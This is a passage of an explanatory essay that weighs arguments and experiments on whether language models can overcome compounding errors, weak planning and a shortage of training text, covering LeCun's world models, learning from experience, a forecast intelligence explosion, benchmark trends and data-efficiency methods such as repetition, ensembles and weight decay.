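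*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a process in which each error left in the context makes the next one more likely. The failure rate at step t is then about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate without earlier errors and c is the strength of their effect. If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the failure rate at step 50 is about 11%. These values are only illustrative, because the paper does not fit the formula to data.

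Theorists disagree about whether a model can undo an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures an output by its distance from a reference answer and assumes that later tokens never reduce that distance. This assumption suits tasks where every token has to match, but not mathematics problems where only the final answer counts. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot take back an early mistake by itself, and proposes training it to erase faulty steps. A model can also leave the mistake in place and write that it was wrong. Both remedies keep the design that LeCun said would have to be abandoned.

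*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that next-token prediction can avoid compounding errors entirely if the model can represent the process it imitates. If it can't, training can fail to find a useful model even when one exists. Nobody knows how closely real language models meet the proof's condition.

LeCun has changed his assessment of what language models can do. In 2024 his slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among their weaknesses. By October 2026, according to The Korea Times, he said that their approach excels at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics. Programs and proofs are long, and one wrong step can ruin them, so his concession counts heavily against the 1% example.

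The formula is still useful for working out how reliable a model has to be. To finish a 500-token answer correctly nine times out of ten, a model can make no more than about one uncorrected fatal error per 4,700 tokens on average. For a 50,000-token task, the limit is about one per 470,000 tokens.

### Planning

LeCun's case for world models depends most on planning, because an agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions has no basis for choosing between them except habit or trial. The Harvard lecture describes a system built around this idea. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, s₀. The system then searches for actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

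C(s_T) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_T), where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, z_t)

The function f is the world model. C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is the penalty for breaking a safety rule along the way. The variable z stands for whatever the system cannot know in advance, which lets the system plan for the average case or the worst one. Engineers have long used this method, called model predictive control, for machines whose behaviour they can describe with equations. LeCun instead wants the system to learn f by observation.

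Long plans also need several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, which would be hopeless to plan as a sequence of muscle movements. Instead, at the top level, the system predicts that reaching an airport will bring him closer to Paris. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, which has to find a taxi, and a still lower level has to get him down to the street.

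A language model does no such search when it produces a token. LeCun points out that it performs a fixed number of computing steps and then commits to the result. But a model can get more computation by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can compare several plans in text. It can also run a program and read the result instead of predicting it.

Tests with toy blocks support this reply only in part. LeCun's slide on planning cites *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022), in which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues found that the models of the time could rarely work out how to rearrange a few stacked blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles, but only 52.8% when the researchers kept the rules and gave the actions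 misleading names. A planner that relied only on the rules would have done equally well on both, so the model was still partly relying on familiar words. Later models may do better.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, proposes a compromise in which a language model translates a description of a situation into a small program that represents it. The program, rather than the language model, then computes what is likely to happen. With this approach, a language model may lack a reliable world model but still be able to write one when needed, at least for situations that code can represent.

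LeCun's planning argument is strongest where an agent can neither try an action safely nor calculate its result. A coding assistant can run a faulty program and repair it, but a robot cannot undo dropping a glass. Some office work is similar, such as sending an offer to a client. In these cases an agent needs some way to predict consequences, but the argument does not show that this requires a separate module trained on sensory data. A language model that correctly writes "if the glass falls, it will break" has predicted a consequence, though researchers are still trying to establish how coherent the knowledge behind such sentences is.

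### AMI Labs and World Labs

Both LeCun and Li have founded companies based on their view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment.

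Paris-based AMI Labs plans to build on JEPA, LeCun's method of predicting abstract representations. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would begin with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months or revenue in six. The October 2026 paper with Balestriero has the company's name on it, but it is about how well text and image models agree and doesn't test whether an agent can plan.

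Li and three colleagues founded World Labs in early 2024, and its first commercial product, Marble, generates three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that the company raised a billion dollars in February 2026 from investors including the chip makers AMD and Nvidia. In July it bought SceniX, a start-up co-founded by the Columbia roboticist Yunzhu Li. The founders of both companies explain the purchase in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) and discuss why robots may need a different kind of training from language models.

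On 28 September 2026, AMD agreed to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. According to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*, the companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, after which Li would become AMD's chief scientist. AMD wants the research to guide the design of its chips and software, which is a good commercial reason to buy the company whether or not language models can reach human level.

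Other researchers have made the same move. Louis Castricato left his studies at Brown University after more than seven years of work on language models and founded Overworld, which develops AI that can navigate a world. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that language-model research had become "just applications". The same article notes that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading chatbot developers, so funding is no guide to who is right. The number of companies that adopt the term "world model" is no guide either. LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

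## The case that both barriers can be passed with present methods

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known argument that text can teach a model about the world. In March 2023, he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a network which learns to predict text well is learning a world model (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Thompson, 2023). Other optimists expect AI agents to escape the shortage of text by learning from their own actions, or expect AI to discover ways of learning from far less data. These arguments are independent, and their supporters often disagree. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of learning from experience, rejects Sutskever's argument outright.

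### Predicting the culprit's name

Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal. To predict the name reliably, a model would have to follow the clues. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network can predict it accurately only by learning about the people and events behind it.

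His reasoning comes from data compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text, and it can save bits only by finding regularities. In a small example from before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one unit had come to track whether a review was favourable.

The novel also shows how weakly training can reward understanding. If there are eight equally plausible suspects, a model that cannot solve the crime needs three bits to encode the culprit's name, while one that has solved it needs almost none. At Chinchilla's 2.9 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 words takes about 360,000 bits, so solving the crime saves less than one part in 100,000. The ability to follow clues helps with other texts too, but learning spelling, style and stock phrases saves far more. A model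 might also guess the culprit from the conventions of detective fiction.

Sutskever accepted that models learn some things slowly from text, such as facts about colour. Yet models trained only on text still learned that red is closer to orange than to blue. He said that people hear only a billion or two words in a lifetime and therefore need their eyes, whereas a model trained on trillions can pick up facts that each text barely reveals. On this view, vision speeds up learning but isn't strictly necessary.

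This is a good reply to LeCun's claim that no amount of text would be enough, but it also makes the shortage of text more serious, because a model that learns about the physical world slowly from text needs a great deal of it. When Huang asked about the shortage, Sutskever said there was probably more data than people realised. Less than two years later, he told NeurIPS that data was limited because there is only one internet.

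In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton objects that language models imitate people, who have world models, without acquiring world models themselves. He thinks the models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. These two kinds of prediction overlap, because people often write down what happened. A model that predicts the last line of a laboratory report, for example, is predicting an outcome. But the model reads only about actions that people chose, so it can mistake an association for an effect, as in the example of the hand that lunges at a falling glass. Experiments on the internals of trained models test Sutskever's claim better than either man's reasoning does.

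### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept much of the case for a data shortage. They write that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system. They also doubt that imitation can make AI superhuman in many important fields. Sutskever disputed this view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

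They propose that agents generate data by acting and observing the results. The data improves with the agent, because a stronger agent can attempt harder things. It also records actions together with their consequences, and such records are scarce according to the fourth premise of the data paradox.

The main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

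Most activities have no equivalent of a proof checker, so Silver and Sutton propose to reward agents with measurements from the world. At present, people often judge an AI's answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. For example, they might rate a cake recipe without tasting the cake. A language tutor's reward could instead come from exam results, and a health assistant's from heart rate and sleep. A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and users would report how satisfied they were so that the network could be corrected when it rewarded the wrong thing.

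Silver and Sutton also want a world model. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how the user's sleep and heart rate would respond. Over months or years, it would compare its predictions with what happened and correct its model.

The difficulty is that real-world experience can take a long time to collect. AlphaProof could make 100 million attempts because each one needed only a computer. If a health assistant had to observe the effect of each recommendation for a month, a million users would take more than eight years to provide 100 million trials. The assistant might need far fewer, but Silver and Sutton give no estimate. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind, which mastered chess, Go and several video games, did not progress from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems. They expect new agents that can operate computers to do so.

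AI companies usually apply this kind of training to a language model. Training on text gives the model enough knowledge to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) then strengthens whatever worked. Patel suggested to Sutton that language models were therefore a sensible place to start, and pointed out that they had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a computer can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

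Sutton's doubts also come from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then let the system learn, but he says that in practice they become attached to the knowledge and neglect the learning.

In the 2026 Sequoia podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they exploited enormous computing power but depend on a finite internet. Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, accepts pretraining but objects that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. He thinks developers would need to train a new model from scratch to use Oak Lab's learning algorithms, rather than apply them to an existing one.

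David Silver has moved even further from language models. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which the British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund has since backed. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The views of the two leading advocates of experience therefore give only weak support to the idea that it will bring today's language models to human level, but stronger support to the idea that scarce text need not stop AI.

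### Learning from less data

Forethought expects AI to get past the data shortage by needing less data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026), a more sceptical essay, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, or 165,000 times as many. Evolution could hardly have stored the missing training data in our genes, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's parameters take up terabytes.

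Making models bigger won't close the gap either. According to the essay, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it would need closer to a seventh.

Forethought takes the human example as proof that much better learning algorithms are possible. It expects AI to discover one during a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, with little growth in computing power. Such an explosion wouldn't need ever-larger training sets, since researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

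AI would develop the new algorithm mainly on digital tasks, so it might not work in a hospital or a factory. Forethought responds that learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm trained networks that mastered each game. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to process text, and it later worked for images, sound and robot control.

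Once AI could learn as efficiently as a person, collecting the data for each job would be quick. A thousand workers recording their screens and surroundings for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although companies might refuse to share their data.

Forethought still expects data to slow the explosion, partly because of what it calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers now improve training data by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations, or asking a model to rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI matches the best people, it will have no better human examples to copy. It would have to create better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

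The other reason is the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, not just the original paper. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that learns slowly may be worse at using its own invention than at using the old design. AI could write the missing tutorials, but that would take time and computing power.

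In Forethought's view, these obstacles would delay an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they last six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster than the first.

The example assumes that each step is delayed by the same proportion. If better data became harder to create as AI moved further beyond human ability, the delay would grow and might cancel the acceleration. Forethought argues that losing human examples makes every step harder by roughly the same amount, but it has no measurements to support this.

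Epoch AI raises the related problem that most of the software progress researchers often credit to better algorithms may come from better data. If so, past progress depended heavily on human knowledge that AI would have to do without. Forethought accepts that this is plausible, but argues that the effect is probably small if progress has not slowed in the many areas where training data is already close to the human ceiling.

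Forethought is much less confident that AI will reach an explosion without a long delay. It says a shortage of text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. There is plenty of code, but little data that shows good judgement about which experiment to run. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task also seems to help only modestly with others. If that continues, developers may have to build separate training for most parts of AI research, which could "significantly delay" the automation of that research.

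### Progress since 2024

On the best available measures, AI progress has not slowed since about 2024, though one might expect it to have done so if good text has been running short since then. One of these measures, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Another comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

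| Model | Date | Epoch AI's index | METR's task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The best score on the index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1, and by nearly 25 points in the 21 months after it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that growth then became about 90% faster, at 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

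The period after GPT-5 is the most informative, because disclosed training set sizes stopped rising after the spring of 2025. The index still rose by about 16 points a year in that period. The comparison is imperfect, since most of the disclosed sizes are for open models and the highest scores are from closed ones.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of tasks that models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method and cut its recent estimates by up to 20%, which is about one month's progress at the 89-day rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates a longer doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

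METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit. METR also described its June 2026 results for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. METR cannot tell from its measurements whether the length of tasks that models can complete has kept growing at the same rate since the spring.

These results are strong evidence against the prediction that a shortage of text would quickly halt progress, but they don't show that the shortage was harmless. Forethought believes that the lack of good text slowed progress in 2025, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it. This can't be tested directly. Companies were also spending far more on computing power and expert-made data, so the steady rise may have become more expensive to sustain.

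Both measures also leave out much of what people do. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and Epoch AI's index relies on benchmarks that computers can run and score, so neither could show a lack of progress in nursing, plumbing or clearing a table.

### From checkable tasks to everything else

Software and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check millions of attempts cheaply and safely. Success at such tasks could lead to human-level AI if the skills transferred widely, but Forethought itself thinks they transfer rather poorly. Developers could instead train models on one job after another. Patel writes that each skill already takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. Patel also explains that this inefficiency may not matter commercially, because a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of uses,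 while each human accountant has to learn accounting separately.

That approach could automate a lot of common office work without any breakthrough in sample efficiency. It works less well for jobs that often involve unforeseen problems, and Patel counts software engineering among them. Experts are also in short supply. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for several leading developers, told Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are only so many top security testers to hire, and that anyone who rushes the work will "just produce slop".

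Physical work is a harder test of present methods. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the difference to safety and practical limits on how quickly cars can learn from each trial. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times more driving data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole childhood as training. Progress on digital tasks is good evidence that AI will become capable at more of them, but weak evidence that it will learn skills that need slow or dangerous practice.

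### Asking AI to solve its own problem

Optimists respond to these limits by saying that AI will find a better way to learn. Patel asks whether AI systems that lack human sample efficiency can do the research needed to achieve it. Transformer describes a similar difficulty with machine-made data. A model must understand messy real-world situations to produce realistic examples of them, but it needs such examples to gain that understanding.

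An AI that needs a lot of data to learn might still discover how to learn from less, because a designer does not need the ability it is trying to build. Evolution produced brains that learn quickly without being able to do so itself, although it took hundreds of millions of years. Research on sample efficiency is also easier to check than most research. An AI can train a small network with a new algorithm and measure how much data the network needs to reach a given loss, which makes this problem more like the programming tasks at which models excel.

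But small tests can mislead. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Researchers therefore need expensive experiments to confirm that an idea works, and good judgement to decide which ideas are worth testing this way. Forethought says this judgement is the part of AI research for which data is scarce.

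Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak at inventing new paradigms. He expects the need for practical data to delay an intelligence explosion by several years. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the breakthroughs will come quickly once AI does the research. Transformer reports that both sides broadly agree that human-level AI requires new discoveries, so even the optimists rely less on present methods themselves than on their ability to produce better ones.

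## Can models learn more from the text there is?

Developers can make up for some missing text with extra computing power, without waiting for AI to invent a better way to learn. The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. Other methods average the predictions of several models, or change what a model has to predict. Researchers have measured real gains from these methods, but mostly in experiments that used less than a ten-thousandth of the text that goes into a leading model.

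### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion. From such results they fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

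D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and r is a constant of about 15. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and each later one is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are therefore worth about 3.7 fresh datasets of the same size, forty passes are worth about 15, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16.

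The figure for forty passes is doubtful, because the formula doesn't allow for extra passes making a model worse. In the experiments, models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training, and the formula underestimated their final loss. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text at the expense of learning patterns that would help it with new text.

Larger models overfit after fewer passes over the same text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They found that the extra loss from training on repeated rather than fresh text depends mainly on R × N / U, the number of repeats multiplied by the number of parameters per unique token. By their formula, the extra loss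 for a model with 300 million parameters is about 0.003 bits per byte (a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens) after four passes over 6 billion tokens, and about 0.04 after four passes over 500 million.

In all these tests, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes at Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Overtraining therefore uses up the stock of text sooner, but also lets developers reuse it more times.

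The order in which a model sees repeated data also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated one part of the data several times before moving on to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model made the same number of passes over the data.

### Weight decay and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training settings, the loss fell and then rose as they made more passes over the text. Increasing the model's size soon stopped helping too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

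The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the largest models in the experiment needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each size, every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed

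L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model halves its distance from the limit of 3.43, whereas in Hoffmann's law it removes only about a fifth of the size penalty. The model therefore approaches its limit quickly. At 1.4 billion parameters it is already within 0.04, and making it larger still would gain very little.

Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 with an ensemble, a group of models that train separately and whose predictions are averaged. All the models trained on the same text, but in different orders and from different random starting points. One theory is that each model picks up some useful patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated that an unlimited number of these models would reach a loss of 3.34.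 The estimate fell to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the text with less weight decay, even though this made the individual models worse.

If both the size and the number of models grow without limit, the estimate is 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The 5.17 figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, but the team also trained ensembles. The usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best of these, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

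Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but distillation can avoid most of it. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text and then trained one student on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, and the student reached 3.36 with an eighth of the parameters. An ordinary model of the student's size scored 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

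Training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so a 5.17-fold gain would postpone a shortage by ln 5.17 / ln 2.4, or about 1.9 years. The measured 3.75-fold gain would postpone it by 1.5 years. Either delay would add to the forecast's allowance for repetition, because Kim and colleagues' baseline recipe already repeats its text.

They also tested a case closer to commercial practice by giving Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but they improved the training settings only for the models trained on less data. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from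 30.6% to 35.8%, and better settings might have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens too.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) built ensembles with less training. They saved a copy of a model every two passes through the data, rather than training each model from scratch, and trained each new copy partly to match the previous one's predictions. With 56 passes, their ensemble matched an ordinary one that had used 256. They report a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency over a much weaker reference model, but an ordinary ensemble already achieves about a 10-fold gain over that model.

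### Hiding some of the words

Diffusion language models seemed to offer another way to learn more from limited text. During training, a diffusion model fills in randomly hidden tokens using the context on both sides, whereas an ordinary model predicts the next token. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the task changes when a passage is repeated. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that, with enough computing power, diffusion models overtake ordinary ones on repeated data.

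Most of that lead came from an unfair comparison. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, which is too close to rank them because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

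Hiding tokens still helps an ordinary model a little. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token in each passage twice, once with the passage intact and once with random tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this method had the same effect as training on 1.28 to 1.34 times as much data, which would postpone a shortage of text by about four months. It also raised the score on a test of yes-or-no questions by 10 percentage points, but the model trained without hidden tokens scored 45%, which is worse than guessing.

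Xu and colleagues also found that the standard scaling law fails when data is scarce and models repeat it. Hoffmann's size and data penalties are separate, so extra text should help small and large models equally. In the experiments it helped large models more, presumably because a small model cannot make full use of even the smaller dataset. The team proposed a law that combines the two shortages before it converts them into a loss:

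L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply a model goes from having too few parameters to having too little text. When the team fitted both laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the runs with 400 million, the new law's typical error was 0.006 and Hoffmann's was 0.031.

Estimates of how far bigger models can make up for missing text usually rely on the older law, so they are less reliable than they appear. The new law is also in doubt at large scale. It implies that an unlimited model with unlimited text would reach a loss of about 0.3, while the curves that Kim and colleagues fitted to text from the same collection level off at around 1.9. The new law and these curves both fit the small experiments well, but at most one of them can be right about very large ones.

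### Practice before language

Another proposal is to train a model on artificial patterns before training it on language, a stage called pre-pretraining. The model might predict sequences of nested brackets, or how a grid of cells changes under a fixed rule. A computer can generate unlimited data of this kind, and the hope is that the model learns to track long-range structure before it uses any scarce text.

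*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier result in which pre-pretraining on the grids lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 5.4%. Changing the random numbers from which training starts then improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared.

They then gave both methods the same computing budget and only 100 million tokens of real text. Repeating the text gave a lower loss than using any of the budget for artificial sequences. By the usual formula for computing power, the budget allowed only two or three passes over the text, so the result does not show what happens once further repetition stops helping.

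When the artificial training was added without reducing the training on language, it did help at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The models also began to forget the artificial patterns as soon as they started training on language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

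The benefit lost at a billion tokens suggests that gains in other small experiments may also disappear with more text. Kim and colleagues have the best evidence that their gains would last. They found a gain of more than five times at every size they tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that the ratio will stay constant. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 20,000 times as much text as the largest of these tests, and nobody has published a comparable experiment near that scale.

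The computation required is a more definite problem. At Hoffmann's ratio, 200 million tokens suit a model with 10 million parameters. The five-model ensemble had 7 billion parameters in total. Even at eight passes per model, training it took more than 5,000 times as many operations as training the smaller model for one pass. Training this way on 100 trillion tokens, roughly the usable stock of public text, would take about 2 × 10^31 operations, more than thirty times the largest training run that Epoch AI projects for 2030.

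Developers can realistically use weaker versions of these methods, and repeating the best text a few times already does little harm to quality. The full fivefold gain is more plausible for specialist subjects with only a few billion tokens of text, or for languages with little writing online.

### How children compare

Children learn language from far fewer words than any of these models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the number at 2 to 7 million a year, including overheard speech. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) allows for up to a million a month. Even at that rate, a person would hear only about 200 million words by age 18.

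By Patel's figures, the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a person is 165,000-fold. Closing it would take more than seven successive gains of the size that Kim and colleagues estimate. The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, though, because the model also learns chemistry, case law and dozens of languages that the person never learns.

One possible explanation is that parents speak to children in a way that makes language easier to learn. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by training models on 29 million words of such speech. It was no better as training data than other text, which suggests that the difference between children and models comes from how children learn.

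Frank's later study found that children also become better learners as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If hearing a word helped equally at every age, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. In records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000.

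Frank applied a similar measure to language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and found values of about 1. Frank acknowledges that part of the children's acceleration may come from maturing memory and faster processing, which have no equivalent in a language model, and that the records come from parents' reports of what children say, so a child who only gets better at speaking appears to learn faster.

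The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old may have heard. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the main 100-million-word track of the 2025 round beat the organisers' own models. Many teams arranged the text from easy to hard, but the most successful entries changed the model's design or training task. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that a model trained to fill in hidden words won the language-task ranking in the 10-million-word track. The fourth round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, as described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

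*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives scores for a model that made ten passes over the 100 million words and learned for itself how to divide words into tokens:

| Skill | Guessing | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50% | 78% |
| Applying what is true of a category to its members | 50% | 58% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 55% |
| Tracking which objects are in which box | 20% | 22% |

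The model learned a lot of grammar but could barely track what was in a box after someone had moved the contents. A child with the same experience of language would know far more about boxes, because the child would also have seen and handled them. The scores show that, with current methods, a child-sized amount of text is not enough to learn such tasks. Larger models trained on more text may do much better, so the scores don't rule out learning these tasks from text.

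### Facts that the text lacks

A lower loss doesn't always mean a model knows more about the world. Xu and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of positions where hiding tokens helped most. About 63% were continuations of words, 16% were in non-English or transliterated text, and 12% were punctuation marks. The correct token was often "and", "of" or a comma, and it was hard to predict because of unusual names or untidy web text just before it.

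Other methods do improve results on tests of knowledge. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble beat their best model with ordinary weight decay by an average of 9% across three tests of science and everyday physical reasoning. Both were trained on the same 200 million tokens, so the ensemble must have made better use of the information in them.

All these methods can make up for a shortage of text, but they can't supply information the text lacks, so even a fortieth pass over the same text won't teach a model how hard to grip a wet glass. It is harder to judge the limit for facts that many texts hint at but none states, such as which colours resemble each other, an example from Sutskever. A more efficient learner should pick up more of these facts from the same text, but none of the experiments measures how much physical knowledge it could recover this way.

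## Can models produce their own training data?

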